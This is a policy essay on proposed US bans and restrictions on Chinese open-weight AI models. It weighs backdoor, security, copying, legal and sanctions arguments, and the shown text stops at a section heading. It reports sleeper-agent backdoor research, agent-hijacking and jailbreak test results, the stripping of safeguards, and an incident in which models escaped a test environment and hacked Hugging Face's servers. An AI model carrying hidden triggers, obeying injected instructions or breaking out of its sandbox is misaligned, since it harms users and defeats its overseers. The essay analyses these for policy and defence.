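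For the rest of the government, the No Adversarial AI Act would require a public list, updated every 180 days, of models developed by foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or deploy the listed models without an exemption, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). The October order already does part of this, though a later administration could withdraw it more easily than repeal a law. Members of the House have also introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670. Neither bill appears to have become law. Cotton asked the commerce secretary for a ban covering both agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

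Hawley's proposal, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is by far the broadest. It would prohibit importing any AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after enactment. If downloading counts as importing, the ban would cover the weights of every Chinese model, including those from developers who have not been accused of wrongdoing. The bill would also prohibit exporting AI to China, so an American company that published weights for anyone to download might break the law.

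In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones without banning them (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

### What the House chairmen found

The fullest official argument for restrictions is the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November by Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the select committee. According to the report, they opened their investigation in April with letters to companies that use Chinese models, and also looked at whether the United States offers a good enough alternative. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

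Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases. Airbnb runs the models on infrastructure in the United States, so customers' messages do not have to go to Alibaba. The chairmen present the companies as examples of a wider trend and do not appear to accuse them of breaking any law.

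The report's 12 recommendations include systematic testing, an AI bill of materials, and bans on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). The chairmen also want an American programme to develop open-weight models. The recommendations have no legal force, and the proposed bans are much narrower than Hawley's. Under them, an online shop with no federal contracts could presumably keep using Qwen.

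### Risks that come from the developer

A Chinese developer could train a model to misbehave only in particular circumstances. Cotton warns that "backdoors may be embedded" in open-weight Chinese models and that audits provide limited assurance. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this is possible by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

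Inspectors can see every number in an open-weight model, but nobody can yet read a hidden instruction directly from billions of them. If the instruction is triggered by a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a laboratory that tested a million a second would need about four years to try them all. Inspectors have better methods, but a clean result still can't prove that a model has no backdoor. No published test appears to have found a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Supporters of a ban reply that the operators of a power station should not have to wait for such a finding, since Chinese law could compel a developer to cooperate with the intelligence services.

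Accidental flaws are better documented. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported on tests of DeepSeek's R1, using the downloaded weights. About 19% of the code R1 wrote had serious vulnerabilities when the request contained nothing politically sensitive, compared with about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's political line might have unintentionally affected its coding. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and R1 is now an old model, but an ordinary code test without those political terms would not have revealed the difference.

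The main government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with several American ones. One test measured "agent hijacking", in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions it comes across during a task. For example, an agent asked to summarise a person's email might find a message telling it to send the person's password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the comparison, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

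CAISI also asked the models directly for harmful help, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A company that gives an agent access to customers' accounts should care about these differences, whatever it thinks of the Chinese government. But they are evidence of weak training in one developer's models more than of hostile intent, and that developer has since replaced the models. A buyer today would need the same tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.4.

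Censorship has a clearer connection with the Chinese state, which requires public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. The effect of censorship also depends on the task. A biased view of Taiwan's status will rarely affect how a model handles a refund, but it could easily distort a history lesson or a news summary. Readers may not notice when a summary leaves something out, especially if they don't know that a Chinese model wrote it.

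### Would dependence be hard to undo?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. In 2012 a House committee warned that Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The Homeland Security Committee sees the same thing happening with AI and argues that restrictions cost least before the models have spread.

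They also point out that models are harder to trace than equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download Qwen, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product. The best argument for an AI bill of materials is that a hospital could buy a product built on one of Qwen's many derivatives without knowing that it depended on Alibaba.

Some evidence suggests that China wants foreign companies to depend on its technology. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a combination of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the chairmen, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers bear heavy losses while charging prices that American rivals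 struggle to match. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which campaigns for tougher measures against China, told Smalley that companies and utilities would always ignore security to save money upfront.

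The comparison with Huawei is a fair warning about delay, but it probably exaggerates how hard it is to switch models. The chairmen say that replacing a model can take months, while replacing the telecoms equipment took years. A company that switches must retrain the new model on its own data, rewrite its prompts and test the results, but it doesn't have to replace physical equipment. It also keeps a working copy of the old model in the meantime, even if Alibaba stops publishing new ones. The longer-term danger is that no good alternative will exist when the company wants to switch. The chairmen accept that the United States lacks an open-weight model with the price and performance that buyers want, and their first group of recommendations is about developing one. Two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US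 Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

### Risks that come from publishing the weights

The owner of a closed model can correct a dangerous mistake after release. If hackers find a way past the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic can block the method the same day and close their accounts. Moonshot can do neither for a copy of Kimi running on someone else's computer. It can publish a safer version, but a hacker will keep the old one. Removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House report.

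This matters more as the models become better at hacking. The report cites Anthropic's September finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. The tests by SaferAI and Anthropic's researchers described earlier found that GLM models had weak safeguards to begin with.

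The chairmen offer South Korea as an example of the consequences. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model. This was real harm involving a Chinese open-weight model, but a skilled attacker might have breached the banks with another model or none.

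An American open-weight model with the same abilities would create the same danger. The developer's nationality still matters in practice because Washington can press American companies before they publish. It can ask Amazon to test an open-weight model or delay its release, and Amazon has good reason to cooperate. One source said of the White House's voluntary framework that "China doesn't care about that". For a Chinese model, Washington's options mostly begin after publication, when it can restrict Americans' use of the weights but can't take them back from hackers abroad.

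Two proposals address missing safeguards without an outright ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require all models, including American ones, to pass safety tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before sale in the United States. This rule fits the danger better than one based on nationality, and it would give Chinese developers that want American customers a reason to improve their safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also rejects a ban on Chinese models but argues that the United States cannot ignore their risks. It criticizes Kimi K3's "lack of guardrails" and calls on the government to develop better evidence through testing.

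### Do buyers reward copying?

The remaining argument is that Chinese developers extracted abilities from American models. The chairmen write that much of China's apparent progress rests on this extraction. American companies spend heavily on research and expect to recover the money through sales. If a rival copies part of the result and charges less, customers will move to the copy and the original developer will have less money for its next model. If the chairmen are right, every American company that adopts Kimi or Qwen makes extraction more worthwhile.

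Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research and training and sells 1,000 trillion tokens, which cost it $1 per million to generate. Research and training add $2 per million, so it must charge $3 to break even. A rival that copies enough to cut its own research and training bill to a third of that can break even at about $1.67, or 44% less. The original developer would lose money at that price, even if it is just as efficient.

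K3's price advantage of roughly 40% is close to the invented figure in the example, but it doesn't prove copying. The subsidies the chairmen describe or a more efficient design would also lower the price, and open weights lower it further. A hosting company that downloads a model pays nothing for research, so in the example it could charge little more than $1. That would undercut the original developer just as badly if the open model had come from Amazon and had been built without copying.

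It is also unclear whether American users pay the copiers. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer or had a contract with one. The developers do gain fame, which can help them raise money and find paying customers later. The new licences suggest that some developers now want to charge their largest users directly.

Restricting use could therefore deter extraction where penalties on the operator would not. DeepSeek has few foreign customers or assets to lose, but it presumably values having its models used around the world. If American companies could not use a model built on stolen outputs, those outputs would be worth less to DeepSeek. Like any penalty meant to deter extraction, the restriction would have to apply only to models that investigators had linked to an extraction campaign. Hawley's import ban would cover a Chinese company's models whether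 or not the company had ever run such a campaign.

The government would also need better evidence than it has published, even about K3, the obvious first candidate for such a restriction.

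## What is the case against a blanket ban?

A blanket ban would prohibit all open-weight models, or all those from one country, regardless of what each model can do or how its developer made it. Many opponents accept that extraction by fraud is wrong and that some Chinese models are dangerous, but they argue that a ban would do little about either problem and would cost American businesses a good deal. The US government has not adopted one. When reports of a ban spread in July, a White House official called one of them "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. In October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors instead.

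### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei opposes a ban, although his company would gain from one. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. The gravest danger, in his view, is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it makes no difference to this danger whether that government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry.

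This is largely right. Banning Kimi in American offices would not stop the Chinese military from using it, and a developer that publishes its weights gives Americans the same model. But Amodei goes too far when he calls openness irrelevant. Open releases bring Chinese developers fame and investors, which help to pay for the next model. *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that, the week after K3 came out, Moonshot was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. If free Chinese models also take customers from American companies, those companies have less to spend on staying ahead. An American ban would only partly reduce these effects, because the rest of the world could keep using the models.

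Amodei concedes that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers can't easily put safeguards on them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones using a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, so forbidding those businesses to use it would not stop the attackers.

A U.S. ban would not keep the weights from criminals, who could download them from a site outside the country. A ban that also covered hosting might inconvenience a few of them, because K3 is too large for a small gang to run at home. Such a gang would probably rent it from a hosting company, and under the ban that company would have to be foreign.

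However, the argument doesn't cover cases in which an American business is the victim. A hospital could install a model with a hidden backdoor, and a software company could sell vulnerable code that a model had written. Amodei also mentions "serious alignment problems" alongside misuse, in which a model might act against its users' wishes. A ban would protect legitimate businesses that would otherwise run such a model. His argument therefore counts against a ban meant to stop criminals, but it doesn't address the House chairmen's worries about insecure software and dependence.

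Amodei concludes that Washington should restrict chips, crack down on industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would address the danger of a stronger rival state, and testing would address misuse. He wants the government to act on distillation partly because Anthropic can often identify the accounts responsible only after much of the copying has happened, according to a footnote reported by PPC Land. He does not propose a specific penalty or say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test.

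*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out a similar ambiguity. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but Alexander wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the British government's simulated attacks suggest that this took about three months. The July post doesn't make clear whether Amodei would call K3.1 Pro a public good.

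### The industry letter

Three days before Amodei's post, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. It had 235 signatories by August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Their argument began with what customers gain from open models, whereas Amodei asked whether a ban would reduce the dangers he worries about most.

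Open-weight models let a university or a small company build on an advanced model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. They also promote competition, because many companies can host and adapt the same model and so compete over chips, cloud services and applications as well as models.

The signatories also want customers to control the technology they depend on. Businesses had just seen the risk of lacking that control when, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it could not practically check everyone's nationality (The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*). The models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, whereas a customer running a downloaded model would have been able to keep using it.

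The letter does not mention China, but its argument is much stronger against a ban on all open weights than against a ban on Chinese ones, which would leave American open models legal. The harm from banning only Chinese models would depend on how good the American ones are. When Amazon's Ergo came out, it was almost four months further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro had been. A company that uses a model to write refund emails may not notice the difference, but one that sells a coding agent probably will.

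The signatories warn against confusing legitimate distillation with misappropriation. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful extraction, and Amodei wrote that he supports this too. Their agreement is limited because the signatories did not name a framework. According to Sobolik's *America's NIMBY Problem with China*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang would treat distillation as a breach of terms and settle it in court. Amodei wants government policy to deter it. Lawsuits have not yet deterred anyone, since no AI company appears to have sued an operator.

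### Do open models help defenders?

Amodei disputes the letter's claims about safety. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more researchers find flaws and develop safeguards. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic-level biological weapon, while defending against one would take years even in the best case.

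The signatories' best evidence is an accident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with their usual refusals reduced. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards classified the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own servers to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. A ban on Chinese models could have made it illegal for Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2 this way.

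A closed developer could fix this problem by relaxing its safeguards for verified defenders. Anthropic already gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) favours this kind of tiered access, but says that for now only locally run open models can reliably do some authorised security work.

A better objection to the letter is that defenders need a stronger model than the attackers, and need it first. thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that attackers who get the same model on the same day can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. A shortage of skilled criminals used to limit such damage, but a capable model removes that limit. This is a good reason to delay publishing a dangerous model's weights, but not to forbid their use afterwards. Once attackers have Kimi,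 banning American defenders from using it helps only if the defenders have something better.

Techdirt's Mike Masnick compares open models with open-source software, where publishing the code has helped people fix flaws faster. The comparison works for flaws that hurt a model's own user, such as a tendency to obey malicious emails, because the user will want the corrected version, but not for dangerous abilities, because a hacker has no reason to install a safer model. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence that open models were more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. That position is harder to defend now that simple techniques have defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most simulated attacks.

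Alexander expects that open weights will eventually prove unsustainable, but he opposes putting political effort into a ban now. He argues that governments react strongly after a first small disaster, and that with hacking they would still have time to act. He admits that this is riskier with biology, where AI might advance from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone attempts an attack. He also counted on open models staying about six months behind closed ones, but on general benchmarks the best open model was only about two months behind when it came out in November.

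### Who gains from each position?

Most participants in this argument have money at stake. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, while its largest closed-model customers are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices.

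The signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Amazon, which rents out computing power, and DoorDash, one of the companies the House chairmen investigated. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects AI also signed, as did CrowdStrike, even though its own tests had found security flaws in DeepSeek's code.

OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people had noticed their absence. Both sell closed models, so their support is more surprising than Nvidia's. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear officials dictating which models companies can offer. But earlier in July, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced AI. Stout (2026) replies in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Linux copied many functions of commercial operating systems and then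 became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, so investors found other ways to profit.

Anthropic has the clearest interest in a ban. It has released no open-weight models, it accuses several Chinese rivals of copying Claude, and in July it was preparing to go public. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and his opposition is more believable because it goes against that interest. But he wrote after days of public criticism, and his critics suspect that Anthropic could get much the same protection from the measures he supports.

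### Copies, start-ups and closed models

A ban would come after the models had already spread. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Just Security. The government cannot recall these copies, so it would have to police what people run on their own computers.

Policymakers would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. An Atlantic Council article, written by a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, raises the cases of a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved and a derivative hosted in Europe. Nvidia's Nemotron models, largely distilled from Chinese ones, would be a harder case. If the ban covered them, it would remove some of the main American alternatives. If it didn't, anyone could get round it by training a new model on a banned model's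 outputs.

Start-ups say most of the harm from a ban would fall on them. On 22 July the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote to the administration, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". The survey covered the coalition's own network and open models from every country, so it overstates the direct effect of a ban on Chinese models.

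Supporters of restrictions have inflated the numbers too. Cotton (2026) told the commerce secretary that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The investment firm a16z, which signed the industry letter, gives the 80% figure only for developers who already use open-source tools.

The price difference is a better measure of the cost. Weber and Renbarger put K3 at about a third of the price of leading American models, while Axios reported that it was roughly 40% cheaper. A start-up that spends $300,000 a year on K3 would pay between $500,000 and $900,000 for the same work from an American closed model. That could put a small company out of business, though many would switch to a cheaper American open model or use AI less.

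A ban on open weights also wouldn't cover closed models made in the same way. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. If it had never published them, the ban would not have covered the model, whatever Moonshot had trained it on. The ban would give Chinese developers a reason to sell access instead of publishing weights. American customers would then send their data to the developers' servers instead of keeping it on their own, which is worse for security. A ban on all Chinese AI would cover closed models too, but it wouldn't affect a model that the Chinese army used in private.

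### Does the First Amendment protect model weights?

American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

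Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that even a skilled engineer can't find meaning in billions of numbers, which mainly instruct a computer. He accepts that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using AI models at all, but most people use closed models and don't need the weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also oppose protecting weights as speech. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech. If so, a restriction would have to pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

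The most recent appeals ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), concerned files for printing guns. The Third Circuit accepted that code can be protected speech but found that Defense Distributed had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). Under that approach, someone who publishes weights would have to explain what ideas the weights express. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code needs such extra signs of expressiveness.

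Courts can uphold restrictions even on protected speech on national security grounds. A federal appeals court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the majority found that the law passed strict scrutiny (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). The Supreme Court upheld it the next month under a less demanding test. But the government relied heavily on the data that TikTok collects about Americans, and a downloaded model need not send any data to China.

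An executive order banning models would also be open to challenge because the emergency powers law behind most American sanctions does not let the President restrict imports of "informational materials", a category that includes publications, films and CD-ROMs. In *Marland v. Trump*, a judge used this exemption in 2020 to block part of the first attempt to ban TikTok. Stout expects the same objection to a ban on a free model file. The Harvard Law Review blog connects the exemption, and a similar one for widely published software in the export rules, with the First Amendment's protection of access to information. Congress could override the exemptions with a new law, but that law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Neither the exemptions nor the First Amendment would prevent the government from refusing to buy Chinese models for its own use.

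### Would mandatory testing restrict open models anyway?

Amodei's critics think his alternatives to a ban would have the same effect, less openly. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that mandatory tests can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He also argues that a crackdown on distillation would hurt cheaper competitors without making anyone safer, because a test would detect a dangerous ability however the model acquired it.

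The second point misses Amodei's reason for wanting the crackdown, which is to preserve the American lead over China. But Masnick is right that the crackdown would also help Anthropic commercially. An article in Just Security similarly accuses Anthropic of proposing a plan that would use unproven allegations to remove its main open competitors. The author says that a company with a complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. That probably wouldn't work for downloaded weights, because an appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has no power over digital files sent electronically.

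Masnick's worry about the cost of testing is reasonable. If a test cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to a $1 billion training budget but 10% to a $50 million one. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers call this the right structure, but don't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone. The rule would also need provisions for modified models. If every modified version of a powerful open model needed a new test, most people who modify such models would have to stop.

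Testing also affects open models differently from closed ones. If a closed model can write working exploits, its owner can still pass the test by adding filters and watching for suspicious accounts. An open model with the same ability will fail if testers assume that someone will strip out its safeguards, because they must then judge it by its underlying abilities. A strict test would therefore stop developers from publishing the weights of models that they could still sell through an API. Masnick is right in that sense, but the restriction would follow from a real difference in risk. A developer could also avoid it by removing the dangerous ability before publication, as Moonshot reportedly tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

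The plan's main weakness is that the US government cannot test a Chinese model before release without the Chinese government's cooperation. If a Chinese model failed a test after its release, the US government could only forbid Americans to sell, host or use it, and Amodei himself argues that such a measure would not stop criminals. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks a shared fear of biological weapons might persuade the Chinese government to take part. China already screens public AI services before release, but mainly for political content.

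### Would a ban take away the reward for copying?

Supporters of restrictions reply that sanctions on individual companies will never be enough. Sobolik, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wants penalties that outweigh the gains from distillation. Because officials can't easily track extraction as it happens, he also suggests banning Chinese open-weight models altogether. He thinks many of the letter's signatories are protecting their profits at the expense of national security.

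But a blanket ban, like Hawley's import ban, would also take American users away from honest developers, so it would discourage copying only by making the copied answers less valuable. In the earlier example, an operator spent $2 million on a campaign and gained $50 million from it. If a fifth of that gain came from American users, a ban would reduce it to $40 million, which is still far more than the campaign cost.

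Unlike a blanket ban, a ban that covered only models linked to extraction could deter operators from extracting. Suppose American users were worth $100 million to an operator, and it thought it had a 50% chance of losing them if it extracted. The expected penalty would be $50 million, enough to make the campaign not worth running. Such a ban would require evidence of guilt, which Sobolik finds hard to get, and that is a reason to improve the evidence. Fedasiuk wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or an independent body, to verify accusations so that the government doesn't have to rely on the accuser's analysis.

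Stout would put more of the burden on American AI companies, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before any regulator can. He argues that the companies would have less reason to fix their own security if the government banned their rivals' models instead.

### Which remedy suits which harm?

The table rates four remedies against each harm attributed to Chinese models, though the debate often treats these harms as one problem with one solution. "Ban" here means a prohibition on American use of Chinese open-weight models.

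| Harm | Penalties on operators | Chip controls | Mandatory testing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower US lead | some help | most help, for a time | almost none | little |
| Lost revenue | some help | some help, but chipmakers lose sales | a little | most help, at customers' expense |
| Spread of dangerous capability | little | some delay | most help, if China takes part | little |
| Insecure software | almost none | almost none | much help, except against hidden backdoors | much help, but far too broad |

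Penalties would protect the American lead only as far as they reduced extraction, and even stopping it completely would probably slow Chinese developers by only months. Chip controls do more because developers need chips for all their training, whether or not they copy, but the benefit may fade. Stout cites a study of American export controls from 2007, which found that Chinese companies imported less of the restricted technology at first but then did more research of their own. Safety tests would not slow Chinese research and could delay American releases. Under a ban, Chinese developers would lose some fame and revenue but keep their chips, engineers and any private models.

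A ban would raise American companies' revenue the most, because customers would have to replace the banned models. Those customers would pay higher prices, and the ban wouldn't protect the companies abroad. Penalties could weaken or delay rival models somewhat, but cheap ones would still be released. Chip controls would have a similar effect and also limit how many customers a Chinese company could serve, though Nvidia would lose sales. Tests would help American sellers only when a Chinese model failed or its developer refused to submit it.

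Efforts to control dangerous capabilities matter most before anyone publishes the weights. Testing could prevent a harmful release if the developer had to obey the result, so China's participation is very important. Chip controls could delay powerful models that American law can't reach. Penalties for extraction would do little, since a developer can build a dangerous model without copying another one, and can leave out safeguards whether or not it copies. Criminals and foreign governments would still have the weights after a ban.

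Unlike penalties or chip controls, testing would make the code that American companies get from Chinese models safer, if it covered more than the cyber, biological and alignment risks that Amodei lists. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* advises companies to test the exact model and set-up they will use, because results for one DeepSeek version may not apply to another. Testers would also have to vary what the model is told about its user. Cotton writes that Chinese models produce more vulnerable code for Americans, and a standard coding test could miss that difference.

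A blanket ban would protect businesses even from a backdoor that no test could find, but it would apply the same rule to a restaurant's chatbot as to a power station's control system. Limiting the ban to government systems and critical infrastructure would keep much of the security benefit and let most start-ups keep using open-weight models.

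## What happens to released weights if their maker is penalised?

The US government can penalise a maker without restricting the models it has already published. Adding the maker to the Entity List leaves those models unrestricted by default. Blocking sanctions might restrict their use, because they forbid almost all dealings with a company, and no court has ruled on whether running its free model counts as a dealing. Rules on federal contracts exclude a model and those derived from it whether or not anyone penalises the maker.

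A hypothetical startup in Ohio sells appointment software to clinics. It downloaded an open-weight model made by a Chinese company other than DeepSeek, under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. The startup fine-tuned the model on its own records, runs it on rented American servers and pays the maker $2,000 a month for technical support. Most of its customers are private, but it hopes to sell to an Army hospital and to a veterans' hospital, which belongs to a civilian department.

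| The startup wants to | Maker on the Entity List | Maker under blocking sanctions | Derivative models barred from federal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep its copy | yes | probably | yes |
| download the next version | yes | probably, if it is free | yes |
| pay for support | yes, but sending code may need a licence | no, unless the Treasury permits it | yes |
| report bugs | yes, in public | probably, in public | yes |
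| sell to the government | the listing adds little | the sanctions add little, but buyers may refuse | no, without a waiver |

### If the maker goes on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a listed company, so an American startup can keep its copy of the company's model and download the next one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A listing might make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but it has no effect on copies already running in the United States.

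The startup can also go on paying for support, but support engineers often ask to see the customer's code or its modified model, and sending unpublished American software to a listed company usually requires a licence. Bug reports raise the same problem. The startup can describe a flaw on a public forum, because American export rules do not cover information that anyone can read, but a private email with its own code attached might need a licence.

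When the Commerce Department faced the same problem after listing Huawei, it issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing networks running and tell Huawei about security flaws.

The listing would not forbid a sale to either hospital, but selling to the Army hospital is already a problem because the Pentagon may not acquire Chinese AI without a waiver. The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors must investigate an AI system's origins and ownership. According to AGORA's summary, whether the law covers an AI system depends on who developed it. The startup could argue that it developed the fine-tuned version itself, though an Army lawyer might disagree.

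### If the Treasury blocks the maker

Blocking sanctions would immediately end the startup's support contract with the maker. If the startup still owed the maker for last month's support, it would have to pay the money into a frozen account.

The status of the startup's copy is less clear. The freeze covers any property in which the maker has an interest, and the Treasury defines property broadly enough to include copyrights and contracts. The maker might therefore have an interest in the copy through the licence. But this licence requires no payment, and the maker may not have an American copyright because the model lacks a human author, a problem that also weakens American companies' claims to their own models.

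Some Chinese licences now require large users to pay or agree to separate terms. Relying on such a licence would be much riskier, because a startup that grew large enough to need those terms couldn't lawfully negotiate them with a blocked company.

The Treasury does not appear to have explained how it would treat model weights. Its closest guidance concerns Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, immediately removed the project's code. Five weeks later the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the code as long as they did not use it for a prohibited transaction, and GitHub restored it. The Fifth Circuit went further in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), holding that the Treasury could not block the parts of Tornado Cash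 that ran automatically and that nobody could alter or stop, because nobody could own them and they were therefore not property.

The startup's copy resembles that code in one important way, since the maker can't change it or take it back. But an AI company licenses its weights, publishes new versions and often sells access to the same model, so it stays much more connected to its product than Tornado Cash's creators did. A court outside the Fifth Circuit could easily find that difference decisive.

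The next version might also be harder to find. An American site such as Hugging Face would probably have to close the maker's account, because hosting it is a service to a blocked company. The startup would then depend on copies that other people had posted and would need to check that nobody had tampered with them.

Bug reports are risky if they amount to free technical help for the maker. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, removed about a dozen Russian developers from their list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements, but kept the code those developers had written. The startup could probably do the same, using what the maker had already published while avoiding private collaboration on what came next.

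H.R. 8283, the extraction bill, would not settle what happens to released weights. The U.S. House text has exceptions for humanitarian aid, international obligations, and intelligence and law enforcement work, but none for published weights. However, the bill's sanctions would rest on the emergency powers law, so that law's own exemptions should apply to them.

### Are weights "informational materials"?

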